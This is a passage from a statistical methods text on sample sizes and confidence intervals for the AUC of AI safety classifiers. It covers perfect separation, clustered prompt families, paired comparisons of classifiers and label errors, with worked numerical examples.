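Neither study tested AUCs much above 0.90. *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (Cho, Matthews and Harel, 2018) reports results for AUCs up to 0.99 with samples of 50 to 200, but only for untransformed intervals. With the DeLong variance, average coverage fell from 91.4% at an AUC of 0.90 to 88.8% at 0.95 and 78.7% at 0.99. The best of the five methods tested reached 89.2% at 0.99. The logit interval should do better at 0.99, but good results at 0.90 don't establish that.

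### Perfect separation

If every dangerous item scores higher than every benign one, the estimated AUC is 1. Every item's share of correctly ranked pairs is also 1, so the DeLong variance is zero. The logit interval can't be calculated because the logit of 1 is infinite.

Shu and Zou ran their simulations with the R package pROC, which gives an interval from 1 to 1 when the evaluation set is perfectly separated. Its manual page, Debian's *ci.Rd*, calls this result misleading, and pROC displays a warning. The bootstrap, which redraws items from the evaluation set with replacement and recalculates the AUC each time, has the same problem because every redrawn set is also perfectly separated.

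Perfect separation was rare in the simulations by Kottas and colleagues. At an AUC of 0.90 with 40 participants, it prevented them from calculating the logit interval in 14 of 10,000 runs. It is much more likely at higher AUCs, especially if the ranking errors come from a few badly scored items.

### An example with an AUC of 0.99

Suppose a laboratory expects an AUC of 0.99 and wants 80% assurance that the lower confidence limit will reach 0.97. With classes of equal size and equal spread, the formula gives 112 items per class.

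A sample of 112 items per class is too small even for normal scores. At an AUC of 0.99, the exact large-sample variance is 43% larger than $f(\theta)/n$, far more than the factor $\pi/3$ allows for. Using the exact variance raises the requirement to 153 items per class. With 112, the assurance equation gives an assurance of about 67%.

The shape of the scores can make things much worse. An AUC of 0.99 means that about 125 of the 12,544 dangerous-benign pairs are misranked on average. With normal scores, these errors involve many items, and almost every set contains some. But a single dangerous item that scores below every benign one produces 112 errors by itself. If 1% of dangerous items do this and the rest score above every benign item (a small missed family), the result depends on how many of them the set contains:

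| Missed dangerous items | Share of evaluation sets | Estimated AUC | Lower limit, logit | Lower limit, exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 1.000 | none | 0.968 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.991 | 0.939 | 0.951 |
| 2 | 21% | 0.982 | 0.931 | 0.937 |
| 3 | 8% | 0.973 | 0.920 | 0.924 |

None of these limits reaches 0.97, and further misses lower them, so the assurance is zero. If the laboratory accepted the software's interval from 1 to 1, it would pass in 32% of evaluations, those in which the set contained none of the items that the classifier gets wrong.

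The exact binomial limit treats each dangerous item as a success or a failure. For a perfect result, it is the success rate at which 112 successes in a row would have a probability of 2.5%:

$$L=0.025^{1/112}=0.968.$$

Even if the classifier makes no ranking errors, the laboratory needs at least 122 dangerous items for the lower confidence limit to reach 0.97. The minimum rises to 183 for a target of 0.98, 368 for 0.99 and 736 for 0.995. The laboratory needs at least as many benign items, because the limit depends on the size of the smaller class.

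These are the sizes at which a perfect result is just good enough, and they give low assurance. With 122 dangerous items, 1% of which the classifier misses on average, only 29% of sets contain no misses. A larger set can tolerate some:

| Dangerous items | Most misses that still pass | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| 122 | 0 | 29% |
| 184 | 1 | 45% |
| 239 | 2 | 57% |
| 290 | 3 | 67% |
| 339 | 4 | 75% |
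| 386 | 5 | 81% |

Between these sizes, adding items lowers the assurance. With 183 items, a single miss still makes the lower bound too low, and a miss is more likely than in a smaller set, so the assurance is only 16%. The sample size formula is smooth and cannot show these jumps. The distribution-free method uses the largest possible variance to be safe, and with that variance the formula gives 634 dangerous items, while the exact calculation requires only 386.

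### Lower limits for a perfect result

There are several ways to get a lower limit when the DeLong method gives none. For 112 dangerous and 112 benign items in perfect order, they produce these figures:

| Method | Lower limit |
|---|---|
| Wilson interval, counting 12,544 pairs | 0.9997 |
| Replace one observation, then use the logit interval | 0.9994 |
| Wilson interval, counting all 224 items | 0.983 |
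| Bayesian interval, Jeffreys prior | 0.978 |
| Exact binomial, 112 items | 0.968 |
| Bayesian interval, uniform prior | 0.968 |
| Wilson interval, counting 112 items | 0.967 |

The Wilson interval is a standard interval for a proportion, and unlike the Wald interval it has a nonzero width when every trial succeeds. Applying it to AUC requires deciding what counts as a trial. In *What a Near-Perfect AUROC Does Not Show*, Kolev, Naskinova and colleagues (2026) tested a blood signature for sepsis that perfectly separated 28 patients from 25 healthy people, which turned out to be an easy comparison. A Wilson interval on the 700 possible pairs would have a lower limit of 0.995. They reject this interval because the pairs reuse the same 53 people and so are not independent. They instead use 25 pairs in which nobody appears twice, and report a one-sided 95% lower bound of 0.887.

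The same argument justifies the exact limit for the classifier. The 224 items form 112 separate pairs, and if the separation is perfect, all 112 are in the right order. If the true AUC were below 0.968, that would happen less than 2.5% of the time, whatever the distribution of the scores. A one-sided 95% limit would be 0.974 and would meet the target, so the laboratory has to choose between the two limits before it sees the data.

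Counting all 224 items does not give this guarantee. Kottas and colleagues counted all participants in their Wilson intervals and got nearly 95% coverage at an AUC of 0.90, but this was partly luck. With normal scores and equal spreads, the variance at that AUC is almost exactly that of a proportion based on all the participants. At lower AUCs the variance is larger than that, and their coverage dropped to 92%. For a classifier that puts a few dangerous items at the very bottom, the variance is twice what this method assumes. *An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis* (2024) found that Wilson intervals for single points on the ROC curve were also too narrow, because they treated the reference group as fixed.

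In *A Wild Bootstrap approach for the selection of biomarkers*, Zapf, Brunner and Konietschke (2015) had one measurement that perfectly separated 26 people with cystic fibrosis from 41 controls, so they changed the highest control value to equal the lowest patient value. They call this conservative because it lowers the estimated AUC and raises the variance, but a single tie barely changes either. With the tie, an ordinary 95% logit interval has a lower limit of about 0.993, while 26 separate patient-control pairs support only 0.868. The limit depends almost entirely on how far the analyst moves the item. In the classifier example, creating one tie gives a limit of 0.9994, but moving one dangerous item to the bottom of the ranking gives 0.939.

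Zapf and colleagues also developed a "wild" bootstrap for small samples. It keeps the original items but multiplies each item's deviation from the average share of won comparisons by a random weight. The results are used to calculate a cut-off that replaces the normal one. In simulations of several tests at once, with AUCs of 0.90 and equal classes, its error rate was between 2.2% and 2.9%, close to the intended 2.5%. The ordinary bootstrap had an error rate of 7.8% with five tests and 50 participants. But under perfect separation all the deviations are zero, so the wild bootstrap fails as well.

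A confidence interval for AUC can be too narrow when the evaluation set has few dangerous items, even if the classifier makes many ranking errors. In *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves*, Tasche (2009) studied credit scores with an AUC of about 0.72, comparing small groups of defaulters with 250 borrowers who had not defaulted. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow with 20 defaulters or fewer.

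A Bayesian interval combines the data with a prior distribution for the share of dangerous items that the classifier misses. A uniform prior treats all shares as equally plausible and gives a lower limit just below 0.968. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight near 0 and 1 and gives 0.978, so of these two priors, the classifier passes only with the Jeffreys prior. A classifier with a true AUC of exactly 0.97 and the same pattern of errors would produce a perfect set of this size 3.3% of the time, so accepting such sets breaks the 2.5% limit. The laboratory could defend a more optimistic prior with evidence from earlier evaluations, but it should then say that its claim rests partly on that evidence.

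After a perfect result, the exact limit is the best choice for a safety claim because it needs no prior and no assumption about the shape of the scores. With scattered ranking errors, the number of missed items is no longer clear, and a binomial interval is not exact for an AUC, as Kottas and colleagues point out. The logit interval is then the natural choice, but switching between the two would reward a trivial error. If one dangerous item ranks just below one benign item, the logit limit is 0.9987, which is higher than the exact limit for a perfect set. The laboratory can prevent this by capping the logit limit at the exact limit for a perfect set of the same size.

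### Simulating the interval that the laboratory will report

The laboratory should write down this whole rule before it chooses a sample size, including what it will report after a perfect result. It can then simulate evaluation sets at the expected AUC, as with pilot scores, and apply the rule to each one to estimate the assurance. At least one run should use normally distributed scores, and another should give a small share of dangerous items the lowest scores.

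In the example, with 386 dangerous items and 1% of them ranked at the bottom, the exact binomial interval gives 81% assurance. The capped logit rule gives 66%, because it fails a set with five misses that the binomial interval passes. The logit rule needs 441 dangerous items to exceed 80%, almost four times the original 112.

A second simulation should set the true AUC to the target, 0.97, and check that no more than about 2.5% of sets pass. This check matters most for unbalanced designs. Zapf and colleagues found that both the logit interval and the wild bootstrap passed far too many tests when one class had nine times as many participants as the other. Their standard case had only about 10 people in the rarer class, so the problem may be milder in a larger evaluation. A laboratory planning nine benign items per dangerous one can check this by simulating its own design.

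## When the items are not independent

Every sample size so far is based on the assumption that items are independent, meaning that the classifier's score on one dangerous prompt does not help predict its score on the next. Evaluation sets often violate this assumption, because writing ten versions of one prompt takes much less work than writing ten unrelated prompts.

### Independent items, not independent pairs

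The pairs behind an AUC are never independent, because each item appears in many of them. With 117 dangerous and 117 benign items, there are 13,689 pairs, and every item appears in 117. Treating the pairs as independent trials would give a standard error of about 0.002, roughly a seventh of the correct 0.013. The DeLong variance avoids this mistake by using one number per item, the share of its pairs that the classifier ranks correctly, but it is valid only if those shares are uncorrelated across items.

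Several common ways of building an evaluation set make them correlated:

- An author writes one template and fills it with different topics, or has a language model paraphrase it.
- A developer samples several answers to each prompt and scores them all.
- A red team tries many attacks on one harmful request, or one attack on many requests.
- An evaluator cuts a conversation into turns and counts each turn as an item.
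- One language model writes all the dangerous items, which then share its habits of phrasing.

One benchmark for misuse monitoring has 2,828 injection traces, but they come from 947 seeds. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives another example, from the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts, for a total of 1,640, and reported that four prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. For one of those four prompts, about half of the sampled answers were worse than the refusal. When bad answers are this rare overall, finding several under one prompt means that answers to the same prompt are far from independent.

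### The design effect

Suppose $m$ items come from one template, their shares of won comparisons each have variance $V$, and any two of the shares have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\left\{mV+m(m-1)\rho V\right\}=\frac{V}{m}\left\{1+(m-1)\rho\right\}.$$

The first term in the brackets on the left comes from the individual items and the second from the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of different items. Independent items would give $V/m$, so the factor $1+(m-1)\rho$ is the design effect. It equals 1 if the template has no influence on the scores, and $m$ if every item from a template gets the same result. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would be equally informative.

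In the main example, the laboratory needed 234 items for 80% assurance that the lower confidence limit would reach 0.90. If the items come in clusters of ten, each cluster belongs to one class and $\rho$ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the requirement rises to about 445 items. Rounded up to whole clusters in each class, that is 23 dangerous and 23 benign clusters, or 460 items.

A laboratory that collected only 234 of these clustered items would have the equivalent of 123 independent ones. Its assurance would be 53% with an interval that allows for clustering. It would pass more often with the ordinary DeLong interval, about 73% of the time, because that interval is too narrow. A classifier whose true AUC is exactly 0.90 would then pass in about 8% of evaluations instead of 2.5%. For a safeguard, these extra false passes are worse than low assurance, because the laboratory has no sign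 that anything is wrong.

### Why ρ should come from ranks

The same problem arises in cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole groups of people to a treatment. Fang, Cao and Li (2026), in *Sample Size Determination for Win Statistics in Cluster-Randomized Trials*, derive variances for several statistics based on wins and losses. One of them is the win difference $W_D$, the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss, which equals $2\theta-1$. For $M$ clusters with an average of $\bar N$ members, a share $q$ of them in the treatment arm, and a probability $\pi_{\text{tie}}$ that a treated and an untreated participant tie,

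$$\operatorname{var}(\hat W_D)\approx\frac{1-\pi_{\text{tie}}^2}{3M\bar N}\left(\frac1q+\frac1{1-q}\right)\left[1+\rho\left\{(1+\text{CV}^2)\bar N-1\right\}\right]-\frac{W_D^2}{M}.$$

The term in square brackets is the design effect, adjusted for unequal cluster sizes. CV is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean. If all clusters have $m$ members, CV is zero and the term reduces to the earlier $1+(m-1)\rho$.

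Here $\rho$ is the rank intracluster correlation, which is the correlation between the positions of two members of the same cluster in the combined outcome distribution of both arms. Fang and colleagues prefer it to the ordinary intracluster correlation because wins and losses depend only on order, whereas the ordinary correlation changes with the scale of measurement. The two are identical for yes-or-no outcomes and nearly equal for normally distributed ones, where an ordinary correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.48. They can differ widely for a guard model's probabilities, most of which lie near 0 or 1.

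A safety laboratory can't use the trial version unchanged, because its formula suits treatments with small effects. With independent items, equal classes and an AUC of 0.95, the formula gives a variance about 3.7 times Shu and Zou's. Pooled ranks also overstate the correlation between items from the same template. Two dangerous items from one template will both rank high because they are dangerous, so at an AUC of 0.95 the pooled rank correlation would be about 0.61 even if templates had no influence. The laboratory can keep the design effect but should calculate $\rho$ separately within each class, using the share of comparisons with the other class that each item wins. This share is also a rank, but only against the other class.

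The choice of scale makes a real difference. Take the guard model from the earlier example, whose log-odds for benign prompts average −6 with a standard deviation of 2, and suppose that two benign prompts from one template have log-odds with a correlation of 0.5. With an AUC of 0.95, an analyst could report any of these values for the same prompts:

| Scale used for the benign items | Correlation within a template | Design effect for 10 items |
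|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.50 | 5.5 |
| Rank among benign items | 0.48 | 5.3 |
| Share of won comparisons | 0.38 | 4.4 |
| Reported probability | 0.29 | 3.6 |

The third row is the correct one for an AUC. Using log-odds overstates the problem, because most benign prompts score below nearly all dangerous ones and small shifts in their scores change few comparisons. Using raw probabilities understates it.

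Unequal cluster sizes further increase the number of items needed. If clusters in the main example still average ten items but the standard deviation of their sizes is also ten, the design effect rises from 1.9 to 2.9, and the laboratory needs about 680 items. Fang and colleagues warn that this correction becomes less reliable when a few clusters supply much of the data. They also assume that a cluster's size is unrelated to its outcomes. An automated red team could easily violate that assumption by writing more variants of the templates that work. The AUC averaged over items would then be lower than the AUC averaged over templates, and the laboratory would have to decide which of the two it is making a claim about.

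### Clusters that hold both classes

In a cluster-randomised trial, all members of a cluster receive the same treatment, so each cluster belongs to one arm. But a cluster in an evaluation set can contain both classes, because authors often pair each dangerous prompt with a harmless one in nearly the same wording to stop a classifier from succeeding by spotting keywords.

Nancy Obuchowski published a variance for this case in 1997. For each cluster $i$, let $D_i$ be the sum, over its dangerous items, of the item's share of won comparisons minus the estimated AUC, and let $C_i$ be the same sum over its benign items. With $K$ clusters in all, of which $K_D$ contain dangerous items and $K_C$ contain benign ones,

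$$\widehat{\operatorname{var}}(\hat\theta)=\frac{K_D}{K_D-1}\frac{\sum D_i^2}{n_D^2}+\frac{K_C}{K_C-1}\frac{\sum C_i^2}{n_C^2}+\frac{K}{K-1}\frac{2\sum D_iC_i}{n_Dn_C}.$$

If every cluster has a single item, the third term is zero and the first two sum to the DeLong variance. If clusters have several items of one class, the first two terms include the design effect without requiring an estimate of $\rho$.

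Matched twins change only the third term. Suppose a template contains the word "kill", which raises the classifier's score for both the dangerous prompt and its benign twin. The dangerous prompt then outscores more benign items than usual, so $D_i$ is positive. Fewer dangerous items than usual outscore the benign twin, so $C_i$ is negative. Their product is negative, and the variance falls because the two deviations offset each other.

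At high AUCs, correlation between twins' scores only modestly reduces the number of pairs required. With normal scores, equal spreads and an AUC of 0.95, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the requirement from 121 to 98 pairs, and even a perfect correlation would lower it by only about a quarter. Most items are already ranked correctly against nearly all items of the other class. A template that raises both twins' scores therefore adds few correct comparisons for the dangerous item, too few to offset much of the loss for the benign one.

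Matching helps more when clusters are large, because it can offset the design effect. Suppose each template supplies ten dangerous and ten benign items, and $\rho$ is 0.1 within each class. Under the normal model, if a template shifts the scores of both classes by the same amount, the overall design effect is about 1.1, compared with 1.9 when each template is used for only one class. But a template can also make the two classes harder to tell apart, for instance by wrapping every request in a role-play. Its dangerous items then score low and its benign ones high, $D_i$ and $C_i$ are both negative, and the design effect can reach 2.9. A laboratory should not count on twins to reduce the number of items it needs until a pilot has shown the sign of the third term.

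### New families or new variants

Writing more variants of the same templates has a limited payoff. With $K$ clusters of $m$ items each, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{Km}{1+(m-1)\rho}<\frac K\rho.$$

However many variants the laboratory writes, $K$ clusters are never worth more than $K/\rho$ independent items. With $\rho=0.1$, ten templates can't be worth more than 100 items. The main example, with one class per cluster and $\rho=0.1$, shows how quickly variants lose their value:

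| Items per cluster | Clusters per class | Items per class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 | 117 |
| 2 | 64 | 128 |
| 5 | 33 | 165 |
| 10 | 23 | 230 |
| 20 | 17 | 340 |
| 50 | 14 | 700 |
| 100 | 13 | 1,300 |

No number of variants would make 11 clusters per class enough. If $\rho$ were 0.5, the laboratory would need at least 59.

The earlier worst case, in which the classifier ranks 5% of dangerous items below every benign one, required 296 dangerous items. If the classifier misses whole families at a time, every item in a family has the same result and $\rho$ is 1. The laboratory then needs 296 families, and adding variants to a family does not reduce that number. Any claim that the classifier covers many unrelated attacks therefore depends on how many families the set contains.

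The same limit applies to crossed designs, though it is less obvious there. A red team that applies 10 jailbreak templates to 100 harmful requests gets 1,000 dangerous items, 100 per template. If two items that share a template have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, and the 1,000 items give about as much information as 92 independent ones. This doesn't yet account for correlation between items that share a request. In the extreme case, one language model writes every dangerous item. The set then has only one cluster at the author level, so no calculation on it can show how scores would vary with a different author.

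The price of a family matters too. If a new family costs $c_F$ to devise and each item in it costs $c_V$ to write and label, the cheapest number of items per family is

$$m=\sqrt{\frac{c_F}{c_V}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

With $200 per family, $8 per item and $\rho=0.1$, the formula gives 15 items per family. The dangerous half of the evaluation set then needs 19 families and costs $6,080, while 117 families with one item each would cost $24,336. But if $\rho$ is actually 0.3 in both classes, 19 families of 15 in each class give an assurance of just under 50%. A laboratory that is unsure of $\rho$ should use more families and fewer items per family than the formula gives. With two items per family, the design effect can't exceed 2, whatever $\rho$ is.

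This analysis treats the families as a sample from a larger population. A laboratory making a claim only about the 19 templates in its set could ignore the variation between them. Safety claims are rarely that narrow, because attackers will use new templates.

### Dependence in published evaluations

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect of clustering on three tests of language models' abilities. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM asks each mathematics question in ten languages. The clustered standard error adds the products of the deviations of questions in the same cluster, so it grows when a model tends to get a whole passage right or wrong. Squaring its ratio to the ordinary standard error gives the design effect:

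| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ratio of standard errors | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 |

By this measure, the effective sample size is about 2,900 for RACE-H and about 1,000 for DROP, although DROP has almost three times as many questions. For MGSM, where every cluster has ten questions, the design effect implies a $\rho$ of about 0.28, well above the 0.1 in the main example.

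Miller also calculates that if questions are uniformly spread from impossible to trivial, having a model answer each one several times can remove at most two thirds of the variance. This is the same ceiling as before. Two answers to the same question have a correlation of one third in this example, so repeated answers to one question can give no more information than single answers to three independent questions.

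These results describe whether a model's answers were correct. Evidence from a safety task comes from Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, who tested whether language models protect users from housing scams. They built 300 conversations from 20 scenario families. Each family describes one rental property and supplies 12 scam conversations and three legitimate ones. A model reads each conversation turn by turn and decides whether to continue, verify, warn or stop. To calculate confidence intervals, Xu and colleagues used a cluster bootstrap: they redrew the 20 families with replacement 10,000 times and kept all of a family's conversations together each time. Comparing their intervals with the ones that 240 independent scam conversations would give yields a rough design effect for each model:

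| Model | Scams where it intervened | 95% interval, by family | Implied design effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0% | 44.6–55.4% | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 92.5–99.2% | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 44.6–66.7% | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2% | 13.3–37.1% | 4.8 |

All four models read the same conversations, yet the design effect varies by a factor of almost seven. So $\rho$ depends on both the classifier and the evaluation set, and a laboratory can't safely reuse a value measured with another classifier. The design effect for GPT-4.1-mini is below 1, probably because every family contains the same mix of four types of scam. A model that reacts to some types and ignores others will therefore have a similar intervention rate in every family.

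Dependence was strongest among the false alarms. GPT-4o intervened in 20% of the 60 legitimate conversations, with an interval from 5% to 40%, almost exactly what 20 independent conversations would give. This is consistent with GPT-4o raising a false alarm on all three legitimate conversations in four families and on none in the other sixteen. The three versions of each legitimate conversation therefore provided little more information about GPT-4o's false-alarm rate than one version would have.

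Dependence between items can matter much less when the items are matched pairs. *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 pairs of situations in which an AI agent is about to take an action. The two members of a pair differ in a single fact that makes the action safe or unsafe, such as whether a policy permits a file transfer. The pairs come from 43 template families. Chen and colleagues resampled the pairs, then whole families, and also repeated the analysis with each family left out in turn. Their main conclusions held every time, and the p-values for differences between models stayed below 10⁻²⁰. One likely reason is that they measured the difference between the safe and unsafe members of each pair, which cancels any effect a template has equally on both.

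Such checks are still unusual. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier models and found none that reported the dependence between items. It recommends publishing $\rho$ and the effective sample size, but its own calculations use assumed values. With 25 prompts per template and a $\rho$ of 0.1, for example, a red-team set's effective sample size would be 29% of its nominal size.

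### Measuring ρ in a pilot

None of these studies estimates $\rho$ for a safety classifier's scores, so a planner has no published value to start from but can estimate $\rho$ from a pilot. Davies Smith, Jairath and Zou (2024) describe most of the steps in *Rank-based estimators of global treatment effects for cluster randomized trials*.

The analyst first turns each score into a win fraction, the share of the other class that it beats. A quick way to calculate this is to take the item's rank among all items, subtract its rank within its own class and divide by the size of the other class. In the six-prompt example from the start, the dangerous prompt that scored 40 ties for second and third place overall, so its overall rank is 2.5. It is the lowest of the three dangerous prompts, so its rank within its class is 1. Its win fraction is (2.5 − 1)/3, or ½, the same share as before. For a benign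 item, the result is one minus its share of won comparisons, which leaves $\rho$ unchanged.

Davies Smith and colleagues then fit a linear mixed model, which splits each win fraction into an average, an effect of the cluster and a remainder. Fitted to one class at a time, the model gives

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{cluster}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{cluster}}+\sigma^2_{\text{remainder}}}.$$

Their trials, like those of Fang and colleagues, assign one treatment to each cluster. If an evaluation set's clusters contain both classes, the laboratory also needs the correlation between the two classes' shares within a cluster, unless it uses Obuchowski's variance directly.

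A small pilot will not measure $\rho$ precisely. With 30 dangerous families of five items and a true $\rho$ of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.07 under normality, and it would be larger for an accurate classifier because its shares are skewed. The estimate could easily be anywhere from zero to 0.25, which for clusters of ten means a design effect between 1 and 3.2. Fang and colleagues advise repeating the calculation over the plausible range and note that values near its top give a safer sample size. The laboratory could also average the assurance over a prior for $\rho$, as the stroke trial described earlier did for the correlation between patients at the same hospital. For the same number of items, a pilot gives more information about new families if it includes many families with a few variants each.

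The final analysis must also account for clustering, or the extra items won't restore the 2.5% error rate. The laboratory can replace DeLong's variance with Obuchowski's in the logit interval, or use a cluster bootstrap of the AUC. In the bootstrap, families that contain only one class should be resampled separately for each class to keep the class sizes stable. Simulations to estimate assurance should also draw whole families from the pilot data, because drawing single items would remove the dependence within families.

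Both methods need a reasonable number of clusters. For small trials, Fang and colleagues replace the normal distribution's cut-off points with those of a t distribution with $M-2$ degrees of freedom. With the 46 clusters in the main example, this raises the requirement by about 5%.

Under perfect separation, both methods fail as the ordinary versions do. The exact binomial limit assumes independent items, so clustering weakens it too. A perfect result on 112 independent dangerous items gave a lower limit of 0.968. If the 112 items come from only 11 templates and $\rho$ is unknown, the laboratory can rely on only one item per template, and the limit falls to 0.715. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* warns against putting an effective sample size into the exact binomial formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. It recommends a beta-binomial model, which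 lets the failure rate vary between clusters, but that model also needs an estimate of $\rho$.

### Two classifiers on the same items

Dependence can also work in the laboratory's favour, since part of the error in the difference between two AUCs cancels when both classifiers score the same items. Shu and Zou adapt their sample size formula to the difference. A difference between two AUCs lies between −1 and 1, so they first rescale it to lie between 0 and 1, where the logit can be used. With AUCs $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ and a target $\Delta_0$ for the lower confidence limit of $\theta_2-\theta_1$,

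$$\theta^*=\frac{\theta_2-\theta_1+1}{2},\qquad \theta_0^*=\frac{\Delta_0+1}{2}.$$

These replace $\theta$ and $\theta_0$ in the formula for a single AUC, and the variance function becomes

$$f(\theta^*)=\frac14\left\{f^{(1)}(\theta_1)+f^{(2)}(\theta_2)-2\rho_{12}\sqrt{f^{(1)}(\theta_1)\,f^{(2)}(\theta_2)}\right\}.$$

Each $f^{(k)}$ is the earlier single-AUC function with that classifier's own spread ratio. The correlation between the two estimated AUCs, $\rho_{12}$, is unrelated to the correlation $\rho$ within clusters. An evaluation needs more items when $\rho$ is high, but a high $\rho_{12}$ reduces the number needed to compare two classifiers.

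Their example again uses the heart scans, where the best method of analysis had an AUC of 0.92 and the worst 0.80. For 80% assurance that the lower confidence limit for the difference in AUC will be at least 0.05, a new study needs 127 participants if $\rho_{12}$ is 0.8, but 434 if it is zero. Setting $\rho_{12}$ to zero is safe when nothing is known about it, because two tests on the same people rarely have negatively correlated results, but here it more than triples the number of participants needed.

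A planner is more likely to know the correlation between the two classifiers' scores than $\rho_{12}$, which is usually lower. In Shu and Zou's simulations with equal spreads, score correlations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 within each class produced correlations of 0.15, 0.42 and 0.71 between the estimated AUCs. With a spread ratio of 2, a score correlation of 0.8 produced an AUC correlation of only 0.63. They set $\rho_{12}$ to 0.8 for the heart scans because the methods' blood flow measurements had correlations of at least 0.88. If 0.8 were instead the correlation between the raw measurements, a $\rho_{12}$ of 0.71 would be more realistic and the study would need about 161 participants.

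When Shu and Zou simulated studies planned for 80% assurance, between 79% and 84% reached their targets. The formula did worse for the smallest studies, with about 60 participants and strongly correlated tests, where the actual assurance was as low as 44% when 50% was planned.

A laboratory with a pilot can avoid converting correlations. For each item, it calculates both classifiers' shares of won comparisons and takes the difference. The variance of these differences within each class then replaces $V_D$ or $V_C$.

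Clusters still matter in a paired comparison, but the relevant $\rho$ is that of the differences between the two classifiers. If a family of prompts is equally hard for both, its effect cancels and the design effect may be close to 1. If only one classifier does badly on the family, the differences within it are all large and have the same sign, and the design effect can be as large as for a single AUC. Miller gives a clustered standard error for paired differences in average scores. Xu and colleagues compare their models by resampling whole families and keeping every model's results on each conversation together, and the same procedure works for the difference between two AUCs.

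## Wrong labels and unrepresentative items

A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, the chance variation in which items end up in the evaluation set. It narrows as the set grows, even if the labels are wrong or the items don't resemble those the classifier will handle in use. In either case, the interval narrows around the wrong AUC, and a larger set makes the laboratory more confident in that value without correcting it.

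In a trial, the labels are hardly ever wrong because the investigators assign the treatment to patients. But a safety laboratory has to judge which prompts are dangerous, and people often disagree about that.

### Label errors unrelated to the score

Suppose a share $e_1$ of the items labelled dangerous are really benign, and a share $e_0$ of those labelled benign are really dangerous. Suppose also that the errors have nothing to do with the score, so that a mislabelled benign item scores like any other benign item. A comparison between one item from each labelled class then falls into one of four cases:

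| Labelled dangerous, really | Labelled benign, really | Probability | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| dangerous | benign | $(1-e_1)(1-e_0)$ | $\theta$ |
| dangerous | dangerous | $(1-e_1)e_0$ | ½ |
| benign | benign | $e_1(1-e_0)$ | ½ |
| benign | dangerous | $e_1e_0$ | $1-\theta$ |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the rows gives the AUC that the laboratory will observe:

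$$\theta_{\text{obs}}=0.5+(1-e_1-e_0)(\theta-0.5).$$

*Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) gives an equivalent equation for training classifiers on unreliable labels. Errors of this kind shrink every AUC's distance from 0.5 by the same factor, so they don't change which of two classifiers is better. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits a 2015 paper by Menon and colleagues with first showing that the best classifier stays the same.

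Wrong labels do much more harm to a test against a fixed target than to a comparison. In the main example, labelling errors of 5% in each class turn a true AUC of 0.95 into an observed one of 0.905. This is so close to the target of 0.90 that the formula requires about 28,000 items instead of 234. The true figure is nearer 31,000, because mislabelled items sit at the wrong end of the ranking and add variance. With only 234 items, the assurance would be about 4%. If the two error shares add up to more than 11%, the observed AUC is below 0.90 and no number of items is enough. With 5% errors in each class, even a perfect classifier would have an observed AUC of only 0.95, so no classifier could meet a target of 0.97 on those labels.

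The shares of wrong labels are fractions of the labelled classes, which matters when the classes are unequal. Suppose a set has 100 dangerous and 900 benign items, and a labeller recognises 95% of the dangerous ones and 98% of the benign ones. The labeller marks 113 items as dangerous, of which 18 are benign, so $e_1$ is 16%. The observed AUC is 0.876, even though 97.7% of the labels are correct.

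### Errors on hard items

Labelling errors unrelated to the classifier's score are the safer kind, because they make good classifiers fail rather than bad ones pass. Real labelling errors are more likely to fall on hard items, which the classifier may also score poorly, and they can then have either effect. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) studies this more general case, in which the chance of a wrong label depends on the item.

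Mislabelled items with middling scores lower the AUC by less than the formula predicts. The AUC falls by more than predicted if the labeller misses disguised attacks that the classifier detects, because those attacks enter the benign class with very high scores.

The most worrying label errors are those that the classifier shares. The classifier described earlier ranks 5% of dangerous items below every benign one and has an AUC of 0.95. If the labeller also mistakes those items for benign, they join the benign class, where their low scores look correct. Every item labelled dangerous then outranks every item labelled benign, so the observed AUC is 1. It would also be 1 if the classifier and the labeller both missed the same 15% of dangerous items and the true AUC were 0.85. Such shared errors are plausible when a language model supplies the labels, because it may have learned from much the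 same text as the classifier.

### How often labellers disagree about harm

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labelled the same 1,050 pairs of prompts and responses. They agreed on 92.6% of the pairs, but mostly on harmless ones. One person marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other marked 103, and the totals imply that only 93 pairs were marked as harmful by both. If the second person were always right, 42% of the pairs the first person marked as harmful would be mislabelled, and random errors at that rate would lower a measured AUC from 0.95 to 0.75. If the first person were always right, random errors at the second person's rate would lower it to 0.87.

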